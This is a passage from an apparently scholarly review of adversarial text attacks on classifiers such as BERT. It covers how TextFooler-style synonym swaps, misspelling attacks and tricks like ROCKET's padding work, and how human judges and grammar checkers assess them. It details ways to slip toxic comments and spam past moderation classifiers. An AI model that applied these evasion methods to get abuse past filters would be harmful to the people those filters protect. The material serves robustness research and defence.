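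Here $F_Y(X)$ is the model's confidence in label $Y$ for the text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without $w$. If deleting a word takes a review from 90% positive to 40% positive, the word scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Words that can change the label by themselves therefore move to the top of the list. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Drop very common words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.
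2. For the highest-scoring word left, collect up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. These vectors come from earlier work that moved synonyms closer together and opposites further apart.
3. Keep only the candidates with the same part of speech.
4. Put each candidate into the sentence and discard it if the Universal Sentence Encoder, the model that TextBugger also used, gives the new sentence too low a similarity score.
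5. If any remaining candidate changes the label, choose the one whose sentence is closest to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and go on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues describe step 4 inconsistently. In their text, they compare the new sentence with the original, but their printed algorithm compares it with the version before the latest replacement. Under the printed rule, small changes could add up until the sentence's similarity to the original is well below the limit. The limit in step 2 is uncertain too. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give it as 0.5, which would allow much looser synonyms.

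On film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, or three to four per review. On SNLI, it cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%. When Jin and colleagues ignored the word ranking and replaced the same share of words at random positions, BERT still got 68.3% of the film reviews right.

The similarity check mattered less. Without it, accuracy on film reviews fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, and the average similarity score was 0.58 instead of 0.65. Jin and colleagues illustrate its benefit with a review that calls computer-animated faces "very expressive". Without the check, "expressive" became "diction". With it, the word became "affective", which is better, but "faces" also became "face" while the verb stayed "are".

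### Who judged the altered texts, and against what

Jin and colleagues took 100 altered film reviews that targeted an LSTM and 100 altered SNLI examples that targeted BERT. For each task they recruited two native English speakers with a university education, who had to pass a trial batch before they started. The judges worked separately and did three things:

- They rated the grammar of each text from 1 to 5, with the original and altered texts shuffled together.
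- They labelled the texts in a shuffled mix, and the researchers counted how often an altered text got the same label as its original.
- They compared each altered text with its original and called it similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0).

| | Film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, original texts | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar, altered texts | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Same label for both versions | 92% | 85% |
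| Similarity in meaning | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The grammar test has a sensible baseline, because the same judges also rated unaltered texts without knowing which were which. The average scores fell by only 0.21 and 0.23, but a few badly damaged sentences could account for losses of that size. If seven of 100 sentences fell from 5 to 2 and the rest kept their scores, the average would fall by 0.21. The original film reviews were in lower case with the punctuation separated from the words, which may be why they scored only 4.22 and could make new errors less obvious.

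Jin and colleagues give "the big metaphorical wave" as an example of smooth output. In the sentence printed as the original, the film "cuts to the knot" of what it means "to face your scares". In the one printed as altered, it "cuts to the core" of what it means "to face your fears". The second version has the ordinary English phrases, so the two are probably in the wrong order. If so, the smooth wording is the reviewer's own.

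The label test has no such baseline, because Jin and colleagues did not measure how often people label the same sentence differently on two readings. This could matter a lot on SNLI, where Feng and colleagues found that crowd workers often disagree with the official label even on unaltered examples. Some of the 15% disagreement in Jin and colleagues' test may therefore be ordinary uncertainty. But a judge who saw both versions of a sentence might have remembered the first label and repeated it, which would raise the agreement. With only 100 texts per task, the margin of error is about five points for the film reviews and seven for SNLI.

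Most of the other user studies measured something different, namely how often people chose the correct label for originals and for altered texts. *LimeAttack* (2023), which says that it follows Jin and colleagues' evaluation, reports this kind of figure for 200 altered film reviews. Its two judges were right on 81.2% of the originals and 76.7% of the altered texts. A comparison of accuracy allows for people's ordinary mistakes, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out. With two labels, if people are right on a share $a$ of the originals and $b$ of the altered texts, the share of pairs that get the same label lies in the range

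$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

For *LimeAttack*, the agreement could be anywhere from 57.9% to 95.5%, so comparing its 4.5-point loss with TextFooler's 92% agreement does not show which attack better preserved people's labels. A study that reported both measures on the original and altered texts would allow such comparisons.

The rule for combining annotators' judgments also affects the result. For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues required at least four out of five annotators to agree on the right label. If each annotator independently picks the right label for a sound text 80% of the time, at least four will do so only 74% of the time, so the rule would reject about a quarter of sound texts. At 90%, it would reject 8%. Such a rule suits a benchmark, where a wrong label does lasting harm, but it makes an attack look worse than a test with two judges does.

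*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) has a useful control for similarity in meaning. Its crowd workers also rated pairs made of two copies of the same original text, which shows how high people score unchanged text. The researchers suspected that long film reviews made it hard for workers to tell whether two texts were identical.

Morris and colleagues object to asking whether two sentences are "similar", because people may say yes when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. They would instead ask whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and accept an average of at least 4. For grammar, they would show judges both versions together and ask whether the change introduced any errors. They say Jin and colleagues never clearly asked their judges this.

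### Checking grammar by machine

Morris and colleagues prefer to check grammar automatically because grammar mostly follows rules. They recommend LanguageTool, a free proofreading program that has thousands of hand-written rules for English and also uses statistics to spot unusual sequences of words. Researchers run it on the original and the altered text, and count a failure when the altered text has more errors. Checking only the altered text would be unfair because people make grammatical errors too, as *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) points out. LanguageTool works poorly on lower-case text that is split into separate words and punctuation marks, like the film reviews in Jin and colleagues' test.

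Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, first tried a version of BERT trained to predict whether sentences are acceptable English. It rated sentences that they describe as word salad as very acceptable. They turned instead to a language model, XLNet, and scored each sentence $s$ by its probability, adjusted for its length $|s|$:

$$\text{acceptability}(s) = \frac{\log P(s)}{\left(\frac{5+|s|}{5+1}\right)^{0.8}}$$

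Longer sentences are less probable because they contain more words, and the score's denominator partly corrects for this. The final measure is the difference between the scores of the altered sentence and the original. Xu and colleagues computed it only for attacks that had fooled the classifier, because a failed attack that changes nothing would get a perfect score. Probability is still an imperfect measure of grammar, since a correct sentence with a rare word can be less probable than an ungrammatical one made of common words.

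They saw no way to automate the test of whether a changed text keeps its original label. Changing "good" to "tolerable" leaves a sentence looking much the same but can turn praise into a complaint, and they argue that only people can decide whether that has happened. A classifier could not decide this because its judgment is what is being tested.

### The errors TextFooler makes

Jin and colleagues list three kinds of error in their own output, including replacements that match the wrong sense of a word. For example, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is a near-synonym of "show" in the sense of giving evidence, but not in the sense of holding something up. The new verb also lacks its "-s", which a part-of-speech filter does not detect if it treats both words simply as verbs.

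Other replacements break the grammar more severely. "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Jin and colleagues explain that "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb, which would let a noun through the filter.

The remaining errors change the correct answer, and which replacements do this depends on the task. In SNLI, "a kid is running" follows from a first sentence about a kid in a red hat who is running. If "kid" in the second sentence is replaced with "girl", it no longer follows, because the kid might be a boy. A model that changes its answer from "follows" to "neither" is then correct, so the altered sentence is not an adversarial example. The same replacement would rarely change the label people give a film review. This is probably one reason label agreement was lower on SNLI.

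Subedi and colleagues built a similar attack on tweets, with a part-of-speech filter and a similarity limit of 0.9, and their printed results have the same weaknesses. The attack changed "pretty bad quality" to "awesomely iffy quality" in one tweet and "stupid bipolar weather" to "rediculous manic weather" in another. They had criticised DeepWordBug for misspellings like "rediculous". Filters on individual words and on the whole sentence evidently let through phrases that English speakers are unlikely to write.

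### The older methods on the two tests

The evidence from the earlier studies gives a more varied picture of misspelling, deletion and insertion than the word "unnatural".

| Method | Do people keep the original label? | Is the text still grammatical? |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Mostly. Readers can usually work out the intended word. | The spelling is wrong, but the sentence structure usually survives, because the misspelled word stands where the correct one stood. |
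| Deletion | Not reliably. The words that a classifier depends on are often the ones that tell people the answer. | Sometimes. A sentence can usually lose an adverb, but not its verb or the adjective after "was". |
| Insertion | Usually for topics, less reliably for opinions. All the original words remain, but new ones can contradict them. | Yes, if a person writes or corrects the addition. No, if a program picks the words one at a time. Even a grammatical addition can be false or irrelevant. |

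The best-supported claim is that people still give a misspelled text its original label. In the TextBugger study, workers labelled the altered texts almost as accurately as the originals. That result depends on misspelling only a few words, since a reader who can recover one misspelled word may give up on a sentence with ten. Whether the text stays grammatical depends partly on the definition of grammar. A grammar checker counts "terrib1e" as an error, but a linguist might call it a spelling mistake in a grammatical sentence.

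There is less evidence on deletion, and it is less direct. Feng and colleagues deleted the words that mattered least to the model, and people did badly on the shortened texts. An attacker deletes the words that matter most, which should harm people's judgments at least as much per word, though the attacker may need fewer deletions. Whether the text stays grammatical depends on which word is deleted, as Samanta and Mehta's "an 2 hours" shows.

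Results for insertion vary the most because the inserted text can be of very different kinds. Liang and colleagues' hand-written additions did not affect how well students chose topics, while the generated sentences in *T3* made people worse at rating restaurant reviews. The aircraft's invented film role is false but passes both tests, because neither checks whether a statement is true.

Jin and colleagues' sentence is therefore fair to gradient-chosen letters and to nonsense phrases, but unfair to Liang and colleagues' insertions. It also omits the older methods' strengths. TextFooler's label agreement of 92% and 85% is no evidence that near-synonyms preserve people's labels better than a few misspellings do. A reader can often recover the original word from a misspelling, but has no reason to correct a near-synonym, because it is a correctly spelled word. TextFooler's advantage is that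 most of its output has no visible errors.

Morris and colleagues sort the methods differently, using four constraints on a successful attack: preserved meaning, grammaticality, a small edit distance and not arousing suspicion. Their table of what each method aims for lists all of these except grammaticality for misspelling attacks, and all four for attacks that insert or remove words. Jin and colleagues instead ask for text that looks "natural and grammatical", which combines grammaticality with not arousing suspicion, though text can meet either requirement without the other. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is an acceptable informal sentence, but anyone who knows the sonnet would suspect that someone had altered it. Conversely, a typing error in an online comment breaks a rule without looking suspicious.

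### Counting only the valid successes

An attack success rate counts every altered text that changes the model's answer, including texts that fail both tests. To find out how many of the successes are valid, a researcher has to multiply the success rate by the share that passes each test. If $s$ is the attack success rate, $h$ the share of successful texts for which people keep the original label, and $g$ the share of those that are also grammatical, then

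$$\text{valid success rate} = s \times h \times g$$

In an invented example, an attack changes a classifier's answer on 80 of 100 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. People keep the original label for 85% of the 80, which leaves 68, and 60% of those are grammatical, which leaves about 41. The classifier's accuracy on the 100 texts seems to fall to 20%, but it falls only to 59% if just these valid examples count as errors.

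Of the 39 lost successes, 12 were texts that people labelled differently. The classifier may have been right to change its answer on these, so they are not evidence against it. The other 27 were ungrammatical, but they did fool the classifier, and people could still tell what their label should be. A researcher who only wants to know whether the classifier understands reviews might keep those 27 and report 68 successes.

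The 60% must come from the texts that passed the label test. Researchers often measure the two rates separately on all the successful texts, and the results may overlap in any way. If 68 of the 80 keep their label and 48 of the 80 are grammatical, the number that pass both tests could be as low as 36 or as high as 48:

$$68 + 48 - 80 = 36 \;\le\; \text{valid} \;\le\; 48$$

Multiplying the rates gives 41 again, but this assumes the two kinds of failure are unrelated. They may well occur together, since a badly mangled sentence is also harder to label, and the true number would then be nearer 48.

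Jin and colleagues' results allow only half of the calculation, because an average grammar score of 4.01 doesn't show how many of the sentences were grammatical. On film reviews, TextFooler cut the LSTM's accuracy from 80.7% to 3.1%, a success rate of about 96%. With 92% label agreement, about 88% of the attacks would remain. On SNLI, the same steps reduce a success rate of about 96% against BERT to 81%.

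In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) make a similar calculation, which they call the real attack success rate. Five annotators, each a native English speaker or certified at the highest level of English, rated how similar the original and altered texts were in meaning on a scale from 1 to 4. A pair passed if its average rating was at least 2.5. The real rate is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of pairs that passed. For TextFooler against RoBERTa, a model derived from BERT, the attack success rate on film reviews was 96.4% and the real rate was 41.5%, which implies that 43 of the 100 rated pairs passed.

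On Yelp reviews, which are much longer, the rate fell from 90.5% to 7.2%, so about 8 of 100 pairs passed. TextFooler changed a smaller share of the words there, 10.6% against 13.2%, but in a long review that is still many more words, and each replacement could damage the meaning.

Their measure is stricter than the valid success rate about meaning. A review can change its meaning and keep its label, so some of the rejected pairs would have passed the label test. The measure is more lenient about grammar, because Herel and colleagues told the annotators to ignore typing errors and grammatical inconsistencies. Some of the accepted pairs would therefore have failed the grammar test.

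## Re-testing the replacements since 2020, and whether naturalness is the right test

Jin and colleagues had two people per task judge TextFooler's output, and concluded that it mostly kept the meaning, label and grammar of the original. From 2020, other researchers tested the same kind of text with more people and more precise questions. Their results were much worse for meaning and grammar, but not for the label. Some researchers also argued that natural-looking text was the wrong goal, because a spammer or an abusive commenter can get a message across in bad English.

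### A clearer question and a stricter attack

Morris and colleagues applied their four constraints (meaning, grammaticality, overlap with the original, and not arousing suspicion) to two synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. GeneticAttack, a 2018 program, uses a genetic algorithm to repeatedly recombine the most promising altered versions of a text. Overlap is easy to compute, so they tested the other three constraints.

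For each attack and dataset, ten crowd workers rated each of 100 successful examples. They saw both versions with the differences highlighted and answered the question that Morris and colleagues recommend, which is whether the changes preserve the meaning. TextFooler scored 3.28 out of 5 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the required 4. In one film review, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". In another, it changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". The classifier changed its answer on both reviews, and many people would also change theirs on the second.

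The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples, 32% of GeneticAttack's, and 38% overall. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as putting "a" before a plural word, as in "a grates, lanky flick". Across 3,115 examples, this happened 20 times in the original texts and 294 times in the altered ones.

In a test of whether altered text raises suspicion, workers read a mix of original and TextFooler-altered film reviews and judged which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They identified 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly marked 19% of the originals as altered.

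Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted. They asked people about pairs of words and pairs of passages to find the similarity scores at which most would accept a change. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, and set a minimum of 0.98 between whole passages. TFAdjusted also rejects any replacement that adds an error according to LanguageTool.

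| Dataset | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The grammar check caused little of this drop in success. Removing it raised TFAdjusted's success rate on short film reviews only from 10.6% to 11.6%, while removing the minimum word similarity raised it to 52.9%. Most grammatical errors apparently came with poor synonyms, which the minimum similarity already excluded.

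The fall in success may overstate how many of TextFooler's examples were unsound, because a threshold rejects good replacements along with bad ones, and some texts that TFAdjusted could not alter may have had acceptable synonyms with lower scores. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the limits on the attack. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than GeneticAttack, but when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% with loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% with strict ones, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

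### Judging one replacement at a time

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, suspected that people overlook a few bad words in a long document, so they asked workers to judge one replacement at a time. They compared TextFooler with PWWS, which takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, and with BERT-Attack and BAE, which use BERT to predict words that could fill the gap. For each attack, workers saw 100 pairs of words on their own and 100 inside an 11-word extract, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree". In a trial run, many workers accepted "good" and "bad" as interchangeable, apparently because both fit the same sentence, so the researchers rewrote the instructions.

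| Attack | Replacements rated above 5, word alone | Replacements rated above 5, in context | Estimated share of successful attacks that keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 22% | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 21% | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 4% | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 0% | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is an estimate, because nobody rated the complete texts. Let $q$ be the share of acceptable replacements and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks that replaced $i$ words. If an altered text is valid only when every replacement in it is acceptable, then

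$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With $q = 0.24$, a text with two replaced words has a 5.8% chance of being valid, and one with three has a 1.4% chance. This is the basis for the claim that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

The formula assumes that the quality of each replacement is independent of the others in the same text. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate generous, since readers probably become less forgiving as changes accumulate. But good replacements may cluster in texts whose important words all have close synonyms, which would make the true share higher. The standard is also strict, because a review that has lost some of its meaning can still be plainly negative. This percentage is therefore not the share of examples with the wrong label.

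Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler succeeded more often because it compares each new version only with the one before it. When they kept the same limits but always compared with the original, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news items and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

Part of the remaining success probably comes from rare words. In the news data, the words TextFooler removed had appeared a median of 736 times in BERT's training examples for the task, and the words it inserted had appeared a median of 18 times. Synonym replacement therefore works partly like misspelling, by swapping a word the classifier has learned for one that was rare in its training examples.

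### What 378 readers thought of nine attacks

The largest test of these methods on people is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, by researchers at the University of Luxembourg. They ran nine word-replacement attacks against a small variant of BERT that classified film and Yelp reviews, and recruited 378 adult readers, 200 through the crowd-work site Prolific. The readers ranged from native speakers to people with limited working English.

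Each reader first saw five altered and five unaltered texts in shuffled order. For each one, the reader labeled it positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. The reader then looked for the replaced words in four more texts, knowing how many words had been replaced, and finally compared those texts with the originals.

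| Texts | Readers chose the right label | Readers suspected a computer | Readers saw new grammar errors | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | | |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 40.6% | 2.11 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 1.70 |

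On the label test, TextFooler's altered texts differed from the originals by about three points, which was not statistically significant. Jin and colleagues' claim that people keep the original label therefore held up reasonably well, but their claims about grammar and naturalness did not. BAE raised the least suspicion of the attacks in the table but did worst on the label test, where readers were scarcely better than chance. Its replacements fit the sentence, but an antonym often fits as well as a synonym.

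The suspicion figures may be too high for ordinary use of these attacks. The researchers sampled texts evenly by the share of words changed, up to 40%, and readers grew more suspicious as that share rose. The texts had at most 50 words, and people might miss more changes in longer ones.

One of the paper's conclusions is probably backwards. The researchers report that readers were more likely to see grammar errors in altered texts that they took for human writing, and infer that grammar has little to do with seeming natural. In their table, readers suspected 73.0% of altered texts when they had answered "no" to the question about grammar and 44.6% when they had answered "yes". But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "no" means the reader had seen errors. On that reading, errors made people more suspicious, as one would expect.

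The attack CLARE supposedly had the most errors when readers saw its texts alone (53.8%) but the fewest new errors when they also saw the originals (16.4%). BERT-Attack showed the reverse (23.7% and 55.4%). These odd results also make sense if the researchers counted "yes, it respects the rules" as "yes, it has errors".

### Were the older methods worse, or less tested?

None of these three studies tested misspelling, phrase insertion or deletion separately on readers. Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues chose synonym and word-replacement attacks. The Luxembourg researchers left out misspellings because people spot them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them, and they warn that people may react differently to insertion and deletion. Their survey of earlier work lists no human evaluation for DeepWordBug, but it lists 297 participants for the misspelling attack TextBugger,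 compared with two for TextFooler and at most 20 for any other word-replacement attack.

The older methods may still be worse on some tests. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks that try to keep a text looking the same from attacks that try to keep its meaning the same. Misspelling is an attack on the text's appearance, and a program can do it without understanding the text. In an earlier study, the Luxembourg researchers and two colleagues ran LanguageTool over successful adversarial examples. Its corrections eliminated 87.4% of DeepWordBug's examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's, so TextFooler is the greater threat to a defender who uses a spelling checker.

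### What an attacker needs from the reader

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) object to the tests themselves. They distinguish between using adversarial text to expose security problems, measure robustness, explain a model and provide training data. Small, clean changes matter for some of these uses. In security, they argue, the attacker wants to get past the detector and convey the harmful content, and the text doesn't have to look unaltered. Their main criteria are success, preserved harmful meaning and few queries, with grammar and small changes secondary.

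They also argue that researchers have imagined the wrong attacker. Someone who wants to post abuse can usually see whether a platform accepted the comment but not the model's confidence, and has no synonym database or language model. Chen and colleagues therefore built an attack called ROCKET from tricks that real users use. It combines misspelling and insertion by adding spaces and stray characters, deleting, swapping and replacing letters, and padding the message with innocent words. For spam filters, the padding is a row of ">" signs, which often separate parts of an email.

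They compared it with earlier attacks on BERT classifiers for five security tasks. Every attack had access only to the classifier's decisions. For toxic comments and fake reviews, three people rated 100 altered texts per attack and task from 0 (the harmful meaning is gone) to 2 (it is intact).

| Attack | Success on hateful tweets | Meaning kept, fake reviews | Meaning kept, toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
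| TextFooler | 10.4% | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, gentler setting | 56.4% | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 1.78 | 1.98 |

Misspelling did better than replacement on the goal that matters most to an abuser. This makes sense for insults, since a near-synonym of a swear word is often mild or absurd. In Chen and colleagues' example, PWWS turned "toaster" into "wassailer".

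The success rates are a less fair comparison, because TextFooler uses changes in the model's confidence to decide which words to replace, and the test withheld the confidence. ROCKET's padding was also extreme. For toxic comments it added the word "peace" 180 times, which accounts for nearly all of the average edit distance of 1,083 characters on tweets of about 14 words. A platform could block such comments with a rule against repetition.

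The argument has the least experimental support for spam, the usual example in this debate. On two collections of emails, no attack succeeded more than 6.5% of the time, even with ROCKET's padding. The classifiers classified more than 99% of the original emails correctly, and the emails were about 300 words long, so plenty of evidence remained after an attacker had changed some of it.

A defence that looks for rare words substituted for common ones was of little use against the simpler tricks. On hateful tweets, it restored the right answer for 85% of TextFooler's successful examples, but only 13% of ROCKET's and at most 6% of DeepWordBug's.

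The Luxembourg researchers argue nearly the opposite in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. They say that invalid or unnatural text is no real threat to systems that people check, and give the example of a fake news story that an attack had altered to mention "Donald Hobo". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different readers. The target of an insult only has to understand it, but someone reading fake news or a phishing email has to believe it, and odd wording exposes the deception. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent.

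Morris and colleagues had already noted that people who download an illegally copied document know that someone has altered it to escape detection, and do not mind as long as they can read it. But an author who alters a plagiarised paper to get it past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, because an examiner will read it.

### Misspellings that people really write

An attacker who wants natural-looking misspellings can copy them from people. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from about 18 million texts, many of them hateful comments and tweets. These included kinds of changes that no standard attack makes, such as "democRATs", "de-pres-sion" and "diiirty". People who wrote this way were often making a point as well as evading a filter.

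Their program, ANTHRO, groups spellings by sound. It extends Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames that keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so that "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO keeps more of the start of the word and treats lookalikes such as "@" and "a" as the same letter. For a target word $w^*$, it offers every collected spelling $w$ that shares its sound code and lies within a small edit distance $d$:

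$$G(w^*) = \{\, w : S(w) = S(w^*),\ \mathrm{Lev}(w^*, w) \le d \,\}$$

Here $S$ is the sound code and $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the edit distance. Like TextBugger, the attack then takes important words in turn and, for each, keeps the spelling that lowers the classifier's confidence most.

Le and colleagues also checked whether people write the misspellings that programs produce. They generated altered versions of offensive words and searched for them in 34 million comments on news sites. For five very common insults, they looked for spellings that at least 50 people had used on Reddit.

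| Program | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |

ANTHRO has an advantage here because its spellings came from the same kinds of website. The DeepWordBug row is also a poor guide to Gao and colleagues' original program, which swaps, deletes, inserts and substitutes letters. Le and colleagues describe the version they used as replacing letters with similar-looking characters. Chen and colleagues took DeepWordBug from the same software toolkit, so their high scores for it may partly reflect letters that look almost unchanged.

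TextBugger's result is more informative because the attack was meant to imitate human errors. About half of its versions of common insults were in real use, but hardly any of its versions of a longer list of offensive words were. When Le and colleagues showed crowd workers TextBugger's and ANTHRO's versions of the same toxic comment, the workers judged ANTHRO's better at keeping the meaning (0.82, where 0.5 would be an even split) and more likely to be written by a human (0.71). Professional annotators gave similar answers. They found "ign0rant" more believable than "ignorajt", and some relied on what they had seen on Reddit and YouTube.

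Looking natural did not weaken the attack. Le and colleagues put three filters in front of the classifiers to remove accents, replace lookalike characters and correct spelling. On average, ANTHRO still succeeded 73.7% of the time and TextBugger 66.3%, while DeepWordBug almost always failed. Spelling correctors mostly cover a fixed list of common mistakes, and abusers keep inventing new ones. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee have since turned misspelled toxic words written by people into a benchmark for content-moderation models.

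### Does training on unrealistic text help?

Artificial examples might still be useful as training material. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, the 2019 survey, accepted ungrammatical examples for this reason alone, arguing that people and grammar checkers would catch them in real use. That argument was too confident, because TextBugger had already fooled several commercial services. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether such examples make good training material.

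They trained a small relative of BERT for one round on ordinary texts and four rounds on altered ones. The altered texts came either from DeepWordBug, which they classed as unrealistic, or from TextFooler, which they classed as realistic. Then they attacked the models with TextFooler.

| Altered texts used in training | Accuracy under attack, film reviews | Offensive tweets | News |
|---|---|---|---|
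| none | 5.5% | 11.6% | 16.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 9.3% | 19.2% | 17.3% |
| TextFooler | 17.7% | 43.2% | 26.1% |

Training on misspellings helped a little, and training on synonyms helped more. The same held against PWWS, an attack neither model had trained on. Training with DeepWordBug for 20 rounds did not close the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the model's representations of DeepWordBug's altered texts lay close together, while those of TextFooler's spread over a wider area near the boundary between the two labels. Training on DeepWordBug's texts left much of that area uncovered.

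The labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" are doubtful, though. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted TextFooler as realistic because Morris and colleagues list synonym attacks as aiming for all four constraints. But Morris and colleagues had also found that TextFooler usually fails to meet them. The experiment is better evidence that a model learns to resist the kind of change it was trained on. It did not test the reverse, whether training on synonym attacks protects a model against misspellings.

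Other results support this. Hauser and colleagues made their training data without running an attack, by replacing up to 40% of the important words with random neighbours in the space of word vectors. The resulting text is very strange, but in the same way as TextFooler's. Training on it cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on news and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp reviews. Also averaging the model's answers over eight randomly altered copies of the text brought both rates below 5%, but they did not let the attack adapt to that step. Le and colleagues trained BERT on human misspellings from a separate collection, which cut ANTHRO's success rates from 71–82% to 30–41%.

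Morris and colleagues found no significant change in robustness when they added TextFooler's or TFAdjusted's examples to the training set and repeated the training with five random starting points. They suggest that Jin and colleagues, who had reported an improvement, may have trained only one model with the examples and one without, and seen a difference due to chance. Dyrmishi and colleagues may have got a different result because they used four rounds of training on altered texts, a stronger treatment than adding one batch of examples to ordinary data.

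### People and language models as judges since 2025

Recent human judgments have been as harsh as the earlier ones. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack, entered in a shared evaluation, that replaces words with a language model's suggestions and also removes words. The attack did well on automatic measures, but human judges found that only 7% of the sampled texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The researchers attribute most of the changed meanings to the replacements, since a language model can suggest an antonym, and suspect that removing words caused much of the nonsense. The sample was narrow, because it came entirely from fact-checking texts, where a small wording change can make a true claim false. Also, 96% of it targeted a model trained to resist attacks,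 which probably forced the program to make more drastic changes.

For reading comprehension, a more direct check is to have people do the task. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) tests models on passages with the kinds of edits real writers make. Two people answered each question from the edited passage, leaving it blank if they thought it had no answer, and a third settled disagreements. If people still get the right answer from an altered passage, it is a fair test of the model, and nobody has to judge whether the two texts are "similar".

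Human judges are slow and expensive, so several researchers now use language models instead. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to compare pairs of altered texts for naturalness, preserved meaning and grammar. The researchers shuffled the order, hid the names of the attacks, and used only the 166 texts on which all three attacks had succeeded. These are sensible precautions, but a comparison only shows which of two texts is better, and both might be unacceptable.

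*LBA* (2026) reports rates instead. It studies the kind of attack Chen and colleagues had asked for, which uses only the classifier's decisions and makes few queries. On short film reviews, GPT-4o's label matched the original for 60.6% to 66.2% of the altered texts, depending on the attack, and it rated 28.4% to 38.0% of them fluent. On news items, the labels matched more often for the three earlier attacks with published figures, at 75.5% to 82.1%, but GPT-4o rated only 9.7% to 13.7% of their texts fluent.

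If GPT-4o judges text as people would, about a third of the successful attacks on film reviews had changed the correct label. But GPT-4o mislabelled 8.5% of the original reviews, so some of these apparent changes are its ordinary mistakes. In other cases, the alteration may have fooled GPT-4o as it had fooled BERT. This method wrongly counts such cases as invalid adversarial examples.
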